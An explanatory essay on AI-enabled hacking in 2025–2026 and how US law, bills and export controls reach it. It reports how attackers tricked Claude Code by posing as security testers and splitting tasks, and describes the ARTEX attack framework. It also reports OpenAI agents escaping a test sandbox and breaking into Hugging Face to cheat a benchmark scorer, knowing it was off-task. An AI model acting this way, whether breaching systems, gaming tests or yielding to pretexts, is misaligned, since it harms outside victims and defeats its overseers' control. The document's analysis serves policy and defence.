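In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

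Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Claude reported what it found, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The operator supplied at most a seventh of the working time in either example.

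The attack was still directed harm, because people chose the targets and approved each escalation. The assumption that a human bad actor is behind the harm would therefore hold even if the AI did 99% of the work, as long as someone had told it whom to attack.

The operators had to deceive Claude to get this help. They posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share of the work on the speed and volume of requests, and could see only what happened on its own service.

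### How attackers adapted in 2026

Within a year, other attackers were using the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports its use by state services, criminal groups and lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents test whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrite it until they couldn't. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

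Attackers also got round identity checks and access limits. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its most powerful models, which is consistent with access limits working, but attackers could also turn to other companies' models.

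Many did so through ARTEX, a free tool that appeared in July 2026. Its developer, known only as Autumn-27, said it was for authorised security testing. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and it divides the work among AI agents. The operator also connects a model, since ARTEX has none of its own. The FBI warned in an alert of 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and had sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI found mostly Chinese models on the attackers' copies. Attackers favoured DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable and cheap. These models showed no observable safeguards when attackers described a break-in as a test.

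The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but other people already had copies. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that these still circulate alongside a commercial version. Check Point, a security company, found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel. This figure measures how far the tool has spread, not how many attacks people have carried out with it.

Counting targets also makes the campaigns look more successful than they were. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attack on users of ConnectWise's backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems. But iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attackers attempted to access that many, and that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised.

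| Campaign | Targets | Break-ins identified |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Roughly 30 organisations | A handful |
| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | More than 2,250 customer systems | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group using ARTEX, 2026 | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine |

Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) notes that the FBI did not say how many organisations attackers had broken into.

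The confirmed damage is still large. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang used ARTEX for most of the attacks and stole about 8.2 million records. The agents at Hugging Face, by comparison, opened only five customer datasets. A thief with the same access would have had reason to copy everything, because stolen data can be sold or used for blackmail. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay.

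The South Korean arrests also show criminal law working as intended. Once police had found the suspects, they did not have to ask whether a machine could have a guilty mind.

### Why the two kinds of harm are hard to count

No public count seems to measure directed and undirected harm in the same way. For directed harm, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The 832 are a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because the company knew enough about them to classify their methods.

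Manifold Security's ledger lists 59 incidents of undirected harm. That is about 14 malicious accounts for every undirected incident, but the ratio means very little. Guru and colleagues counted accounts at a single company, while Manifold counted incidents across many. A single incident can also involve many agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, where some 700 took part. Anthropic also employs a team to look for malicious users, whereas several developers found their agents' break-ins only when they went back through old test records.

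Official statistics have a similar bias. The FBI has added a section on AI to its annual report on digital crime, according to CyberScoop, but a crime report is a poor source on harm that may not be a crime. The International AI Safety Report 2026 separates loss of control from malicious use, but that distinction doesn't show which is more common.

Guru and colleagues set out to find malicious users, but their risk score does not depend on malice alone. Risk formulas often multiply their factors, which would give a user with no bad intent a score of zero. They added the factors instead, because an inexperienced user might produce a self-spreading attack program by accident, and they wanted their system to detect that.

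### Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a broader theory behind this view. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, with people and organisations remaining in control, and they warn that drastic measures based on the premise of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse.

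They do not expect developers to solve misuse by training better-behaved models. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, quotes them comparing this to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". It also reports their objection that the idea of catastrophic misalignment assumes people will let AI act by itself where the stakes are high. They argue that people who run safety-critical systems do not work that way. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this argument, since OpenAI's agents worked for days without effective supervision.

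Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a paper and book project with Kapoor, Narayanan says "we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks, though work remains. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson examined their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and found it useful on economics but unconvincing on safety (Thompson, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, urging governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They warned that governments may otherwise have to fall back on nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. They consider this more onerous and less effective than resilience, and "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint".

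That makes them awkward allies for anyone defending the four instruments, since export controls and access restrictions are both forms of nonproliferation. The history of ARTEX supports their view, because withdrawing the original code did not remove the copies. The FBI came closer to resilience when it advised organisations at risk to secure their internet-facing applications and limit how quickly anyone can send requests to sensitive systems. Those precautions would work equally well against an agent that nobody had told to attack.

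### Obedient models and malicious users

Making AI systems obey people more reliably should reduce harm that no human intends, but it could also make them better tools for criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this trade-off for hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. A misaligned system of this kind might seize power to pursue its own goals, while an aligned one would pursue the goals of whoever controlled it, which might be malicious. Nobody could carry out a long criminal plan with a system that kept ignoring instructions, so the most serious misuse requires some degree of alignment.

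The paper applies this reasoning to current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to make the model more helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make it more useful to an attacker. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users regularly find ways round it, and someone able to retrain the model can remove it cheaply. Another method, representation engineering, directly alters the model's internal activity. It gives finer control, but so far mainly to the developer or anyone else who has the weights.

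Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is inevitable. A developer could, in principle, align a system with everyone's interests, not only its user's. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, might reduce misuse without giving anyone finer control. They call their conclusion "necessarily speculative" and suggest the trade-off may exist in a milder form for current systems.

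If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, progress on misalignment would make human misuse a larger share of the remaining danger, and perhaps more dangerous in absolute terms. That is a good reason to keep rules aimed at bad actors, but not to neglect undirected harm, because the trade-off applies mostly to technical methods. They list know-your-customer requirements, clearer liability and independent risk assessments among the measures that could reduce one danger without increasing the other. They do not test how well identity checks would work against a misaligned system.

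### Past frequency and the worst case

The record of directed attacks is a poor guide to future threats if AI is changing quickly. When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, it cited tests in which AI's cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. At that pace they would grow sixteenfold in two years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

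More capable AI also gives criminals better tools, so capability alone does not make undirected harm a larger share of the total. The number of agents may matter more. Suppose that one agent run in ten million ends in an unrequested break-in. Ten million runs a day would produce one break-in a day, and a billion would produce 100, with no increase in the number of criminals. Improved agents could lower that rate. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper co-written by Kapoor, Narayanan and others urges developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. But AI also lets a small gang run several campaigns at once, so directed harm could grow just as fast.

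Even if rules aimed at human wrongdoers suit most cases, they can miss a rare disaster that nobody intended. But the worst case could equally be deliberate. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic had blocked research by malicious users that could have led to biological weapons. Preparing for the most severe harms therefore means preparing for both deliberate and unintended ones, without assuming that the unintended ones would be worse.

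Patel's argument about resources holds for police time, since an investigator assigned to a failed test cannot also pursue an extortion gang. It is much weaker against safety rules for developers, because requiring OpenAI to build a more secure sandbox would cost the company money but take few FBI agents away from their cases.

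## Can hacking law reach harm that nobody intended?

An FBI agent who took on the Hugging Face case would need a crime to investigate, most likely a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute. Critics have long called the law too broad. Prosecutors used it to charge Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had bulk-downloaded academic papers he was entitled to read. He faced up to 35 years in prison (Voss, 2026, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*).

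The Act covers nearly everything the AI agents did at Hugging Face, but it requires a person to have intended it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any of it. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness could be enough. Two senators announced a bill in October 2026 that would make that disagreement matter less.

### What each clause requires

The Act is section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Clause (a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one has, and so obtain information. The computer only has to affect interstate or foreign commerce, and almost any computer connected to the internet does. The offender doesn't have to damage anything or make money. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code, so a person who had sent them there would be guilty.

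Clause (a)(4), on fraud, requires the offender to act knowingly and with intent to defraud, and to obtain something of value through the break-in. It fits this case poorly because the agents were planning to deceive the automated scorer of OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI would be both the suspect and the victim of any fraud.

Clause (a)(5) concerns damage and has three forms. Form (A) covers someone who knowingly sends a program or command and intends the damage it does, such as the author of a destructive virus. It does not require any access. Form (B) covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Form (C) also requires intentional unauthorised access, but it requires no particular state of mind about the damage and loss that follow, so even accidental harm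 counts.

| Clause | Mental element for getting in | Mental element for the result | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intent | None | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
| (a)(4), fraud | Knowledge | Intent to defraud | Five years |
| (a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | No access needed, but the sender must act knowingly | Intent to cause damage | Ten years, or up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
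| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness | Five years |
| (a)(5)(C), other damage | Intent | None | One year |

The five- and ten-year prison terms under (a)(5) apply only if the crime causes certain harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers.

Any charge under (a)(5) faces a further problem, because it is unclear whether Hugging Face suffered damage as the Act defines it. The Act defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information, and loss as a victim's reasonable costs, including the cost of responding. The cost of the forensic specialists Hugging Face hired is plainly a loss. But copying a file does not obviously impair it, and the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. A prosecutor would have to argue that the machines Hugging Face rebuilt had lost their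 integrity because an intruder had controlled them. That argument is reasonable, but a charge under (a)(2) would not need it.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

Federal prosecutors also follow the U.S. Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a charging policy for this statute last updated in May 2022. They may charge someone with unauthorised access only if that person knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Prosecutors might prove this with a technical barrier the defendant ran into, a warning the defendant received, or the defendant's own words. In the Hugging Face case, the best such evidence is the written reasoning in which the agents described the attack as outside their tasks. Nobody has published similar evidence from an employee.

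Prosecutors should also decline a case if the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. This exception covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI was testing security, but the exception does not fit the break-in well because the agents entered Hugging Face to learn how to cheat. OpenAI's stronger argument would be that no employee knew about the access.

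The policy is internal guidance, so the department could relax it without asking Congress. That would not help much, because the word "intentionally" is in the statute itself. The policy lists a new or expanding area of crime and a novel technique among the reasons to prosecute, and both fit the agents.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to give priority to hacking cases that involve AI (Executive Order 14409). *AI Gone Rogue*, a Ballard Spahr analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argues that companies testing agents with weakened safeguards may now face legal risks that did not exist a few months earlier. Voss, a software developer who says he is not a lawyer, objects that the order creates no new offences and targets people who use agents deliberately. The order's wording supports him, because it refers to anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access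 or damage a computer", which fits the criminals using ARTEX much better than it fits OpenAI.

### Charging the model

The agents themselves come closest to meeting the mental element. They set out to enter Hugging Face, recorded that they should not, and went ahead. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point at a Senate hearing on 30 September when he suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports. The result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

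The obstacle is that the law does not treat a model as a person. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said the law has never had to deal with intent forming in anything that is not human, and he doubts that courts are ready to do so (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). A court would probably not stretch the Act's definition of "person" to cover software. The definition ends with the words "legal or other entity", but everything else it lists is an individual or an organisation.

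Convicting a model would achieve little anyway. Voss cites *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, in which Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch make the best case they can for convicting AI systems by comparing them to companies, then reject the idea. They conclude that it would take enormous changes to the law, while smaller changes and more civil liability would bring most of the benefit. The closest thing to an arrest came in 2015, when police seized the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that a Swiss art collective had given $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from illegal online markets. It had bought ten ecstasy pills. The police held the bot for three months, returned it without the pills and charged nobody.

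### Charging an employee

An old doctrine lets a court convict someone who commits a crime through a creature or person that cannot be guilty. If a man orders his dog to attack a neighbour, the law treats the attack as his. Voss points out that the doctrine applies only if the man intended the attack.

The employees most open to blame are those who saw the earlier escapes and let the tests continue or resume. They intended the agents to break into practice programs on OpenAI's own computers, which OpenAI was free to permit. On the published record, none of them knew before 20 July that the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. On an ordinary reading, that rules out (a)(2), (a)(4) and all three forms of (a)(5), because an employee cannot intentionally access or damage a computer without knowing that it is involved.

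The answer could be different if an engineer had noticed on 11 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face and left them running overnight to see how far they would get. The engineer would then have known the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional from that moment.

### Charging the company

The Act defines a person to include corporations, so a company can be a defendant. But a company's guilt usually depends on an employee's intent, so if no OpenAI employee committed the offence, prosecutors have no offence to attribute to OpenAI.

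Courts have sometimes been more flexible about what a company knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, even though the trial judge had let the jury add together what different employees knew. The same approach would matter at OpenAI, where different teams knew of different warning signs. Taken together, the staff knew by 7 July that agents could reach the internet, communicate and attack an internal service. But that is knowledge of a danger, and combining it across employees cannot establish an intention to enter Hugging Face if no employee had one.

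Prosecutors cannot avoid this problem by charging OpenAI with aiding and abetting. That charge requires someone else to have committed a crime, and nobody has when an agent acts without being asked.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Cohen and colleagues think that (a)(5)(B), the clause on reckless damage, could cover harm that nobody intended. A prosecutor could argue that running such a test with the filters off and a limited connection to the outside world showed reckless disregard of a known risk.

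The weakness in this argument is that the clause requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness describes only how the offender treats the damage. Someone who breaks in just to read a company's files but recklessly crashes its server fits the clause. Voss makes this objection when he says there is no such thing as negligently hacking someone. By his account, OpenAI's carelessness could matter only if OpenAI had first meant to access Hugging Face's computers.

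Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a carmaker sent customers' vehicles a software update that caused unintended damage. The court held that the car's owner had adequately alleged the intent that the Act requires. But Porsche and Morris both intended the access, so the two cases support liability for unintended damage that follows intended access. Neither deals with access that the defendant was trying to prevent.

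For the clause to apply, a prosecutor would need to treat the agents' access as OpenAI's own intentional act. *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, offers a theory for this. Gervais and Nay argue, according to Voss, that courts infer and assign legal intent to decide who must answer for an act, and have never simply reported what was in someone's head. On their view, courts could therefore attribute an AI system's acts to the people behind it without calling the system a person. Voss finds the argument persuasive but sees no existing law that makes this attribution. A criminal court would also have good reason to hesitate, because defendants are entitled to know in advance what counts as a crime.

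The question of intent is much easier when a company sends its agent somewhere on purpose, as in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's browser agent logged in to Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and nobody had to ask whether Perplexity wanted it there. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, which an appeal court then put on hold.

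Experienced lawyers mostly doubt that a prosecution over Hugging Face would succeed. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told The Straits Times that a company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. That is a demanding version of recklessness, closer to what lawyers usually call knowledge, and OpenAI's conduct before the attack probably would not meet it.

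British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 allows recklessness about whether an act will impair a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. An employee who started a permitted test would not know that the agents would turn it into an unauthorised act against someone else.

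### When a company has been warned

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks companies are losing the defence of ignorance. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke into another organisation could say it had not known this might happen. After a second, third or fourth incident, he would treat any further break-in as at least a knowing one.

OpenAI had warnings before July. On 11 May, researchers from OpenAI and several other institutions published the paper describing ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the test. Voss reports that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in their trials, but 90 did not count because the model used a different flaw from the one it was assigned. The researchers also ran the model with OpenAI's normal filters on, and the filters blocked every attempted attack. OpenAI therefore had published evidence that its models went outside the limits of this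 task and that filters would stop them. This is weaker evidence that a model would attack an outside company, because using the wrong flaw in a practice program is very different from leaving the test altogether.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a possible earlier attack on outsiders. In May, hundreds of malicious packages forced RubyGems, a public library of software, to suspend new accounts, and independent researchers later connected the packages to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it is investigating. Even if the connection is real, it would help a prosecutor only if someone at OpenAI knew about it before the July tests.

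Kajunju's argument is strongest when made statistically. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If it repeated that many runs under the same conditions, with the same independent risk in each, the chance of at least one more break-in would be about 95%. That comes close to Calo's "substantially certain", but the company would not know which run would go wrong or whose computers it would reach. A large carmaker can be just as certain that somebody will die in one of its cars this year, and no court would conclude that it intentionally killed the victim. Repetition is therefore good evidence that a company knew of a risk, but it does not by itself make a particular break-in intentional. A company could also argue that the earlier rate no longer applied because the conditions had changed, but only if it had changed them.

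Just Security defines wilful blindness as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. In criminal law, a court can treat a defendant who does this as if they had known those facts. The doctrine would apply to a developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning of problems, but not to one that monitored its agents badly.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, who approved it and what containment the company relied on, because a documented risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. The same document could also prove that the company knew of the risk. It would help the defence only if the precautions were a sensible response to the dangers it listed.

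### Civil claims and the lack of rulings

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the Hugging Face attack, and no court appears to have decided whether the Act covers a break-in that nobody asked an agent to carry out. Hugging Face is unlikely to bring the first case. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, though he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

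The Act lets victims sue for compensation or an injunction within two years. Cohen and colleagues see this as another route to holding a developer liable. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the victim must still show a violation of the Act, which requires intentional access. The Act also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim who accused a developer of carelessly training a dangerous model would face that bar, and would do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

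A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under state law instead, using California's hacking statute and Unfair Competition Law. It argues that the company cannot escape the consequences of unsafe acts by blaming an AI. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI is contesting the suit, citing the technical report it published and a model it held back. The firm warns that state hacking laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct. The case could still produce the first ruling on whether an agent's break-in counts as its operator's.

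### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act would create separate tests for operators and developers, according to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology.

An operator would be liable under the hacking statute for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The operator would no longer have to intend the break-in. This wording seems to make the agent the reckless party, so a court would have to decide what recklessness means in software. Hawley described the test differently in a newspaper article that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". His version is easier to apply because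 courts already know how to judge whether a person was reckless.

A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The phrase "had reason to know" makes this test stricter than anything in the current statute, because it would cover a developer that never considered the danger but should have, which is close to negligence. Hawley's article mentions only developers that know what their agents can do. The difference would matter little to OpenAI, which was measuring its models' hacking ability when they escaped, but it could matter a great deal to a small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model and never tests it for hacking.

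The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Under the current Act, only someone who has suffered damage or loss can bring such a suit. Hawley said the bill would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time".

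Dickinson Wright notes that a major AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can decide which company pays, but it could not transfer a developer's conviction or prison sentence under the bill to its customers.

The bill has not become law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, while Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as announced. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen if it passed. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, and the September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Even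 if the bill passes, prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a different bill with a confusingly similar name. Its name stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer, according to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack.

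### What the bill would change

The bill would change little for someone who deliberately uses an agent to cause harm, because sending an agent to steal data is already an offence under (a)(2). It could make a large difference to the agent's developer, who today is guilty of helping only if the developer wanted the crime to succeed.

Just Security illustrates how hard that is to prove with the case of FedEx, which prosecutors charged in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Officials had warned the company several times, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted they could prove intent. By contrast, managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, were convicted after staff edited prostitution ads to disguise them. An AI developer that sells the same model to everyone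 looks more like FedEx. Under the bill, it could be guilty anyway if it neglected reasonable safeguards. But US courts would struggle to reach the Chinese developers whose models the FBI found on most copies of ARTEX.

The bill would make the most difference when AI agents cause harm that nobody directed and their operator is known. If the Hugging Face attack happened again after the bill passed, prosecutors would not need to prove that an employee meant the agents to go there. OpenAI would have run the agents knowingly and known that they could hack, so the trial would be about whether a sandbox that had already leaked was a reasonable safeguard for models with their filters off. A negligence suit would raise much the same issue, but under the bill prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt and executives could go to prison.

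Some lawyers think this goes too far. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that participants at a panel in Washington on 13 October warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent had broken the law. The concern is fair when the developer took sensible precautions and was unlucky. It is less convincing when the developer ignored repeated escapes, since other areas of criminal law already punish people for ignoring a known danger to others.

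Ordinary users would be operators too. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's Pilates booking knowingly ran it, and a court might consider the cancellation unauthorised. If he has to be reckless himself, he would be safe the first time, because he had no reason to expect the cancellation, but if the agent's recklessness is enough, he could be liable. The wording therefore matters much more to users than to OpenAI, which had plenty of warning.

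The operator's test cannot be applied when a system has no operator. If a firm sets an agent to chase unpaid invoices and then closes, prosecutors cannot charge the firm when the agent later breaks into a debtor's e-mail. They could still pursue the developer if investigators could identify the agent's model and show that it lacked reasonable safeguards when the firm acquired it. If several people had modified an open-weight model, investigators might not be able to tell whose safeguards had failed. In either case, an injunction would help only if somebody could still switch the agent off. The threat of prosecution could prevent such harm only by giving the developer a reason to build better safeguards before the firm used the model. Hawley told the September hearing that he expected the threat to have that effect.

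## Do export controls and access limits reach harm that starts inside a developer?

Prosecution comes after the damage, but export controls and access restrictions apply earlier, so they might prevent harm that nobody intended. They apply when someone sells chips to a buyer or gives a user access to a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, which required neither.

The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, four months after the attack. The new rule is strict about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but it does not restrict what an American developer does in its own American data centre. Access restrictions have much the same gap, because a developer already has access to its own models.

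### Chips that serve customers in another country

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. This requirement did not cover renting. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes how a customer in a restricted country could log in and use the computing power of an American chip that sat legally in an overseas data centre and never moved.

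The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Once chip sales to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

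BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this practice. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term, but the new wording covers the same chips. BIS lists dangers including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. These are all directed harms, in which a government or company uses AI against the United States.

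### What a supplier has to know

The main provision is a new § 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted.

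Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier that thinks a data centre will very likely serve a Chinese company therefore cannot defend itself by saying it wasn't certain.

A supplier also cannot protect itself by not asking questions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a note to § 744.24 under which suppliers should obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The hacking statute gives prosecutors no similar presumption about what an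 OpenAI employee intended. However, the export presumption settles only whether a licence was necessary. A criminal conviction may still require proof that the supplier broke the law wilfully.

Legal 500 turns the duty into a set of questions:

- Who signs the contract, and who benefits from the computing?
- Where does the customer's ultimate parent have its headquarters?
- Is an intermediary renting chips or training models for a restricted company?
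- Does the customer use capacity at several connected sites?
- Has the use of the chips changed since they were installed?

Data centres may struggle to answer the questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing contracts may not entitle them to information about their customers' customers. None of the questions is about what a customer's software might do without being told to.

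Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs its own licence if, after the chips are sold, it starts providing restricted companies with more computing power than the threshold allows, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Egan and Heim objected in 2023 that an exporter loses control of a chip once it has shipped. The new rule partly addresses this objection by giving the chip's owner a continuing obligation, but BIS still has to discover that the use has changed.

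Under a separate requirement, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. National Law Review reports that suppliers relying on this exception must tell BIS every month who received the chips, how many they received and how powerful the chips are. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

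### The threshold in chips

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, the formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × number of bits in each operation

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989.5 trillion of these steps a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

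Section 744.24 applies above 12 million TPP (total processing performance). One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 H100s fall just below the threshold and 758 exceed it. National Law Review gives the equivalent number for newer chips.

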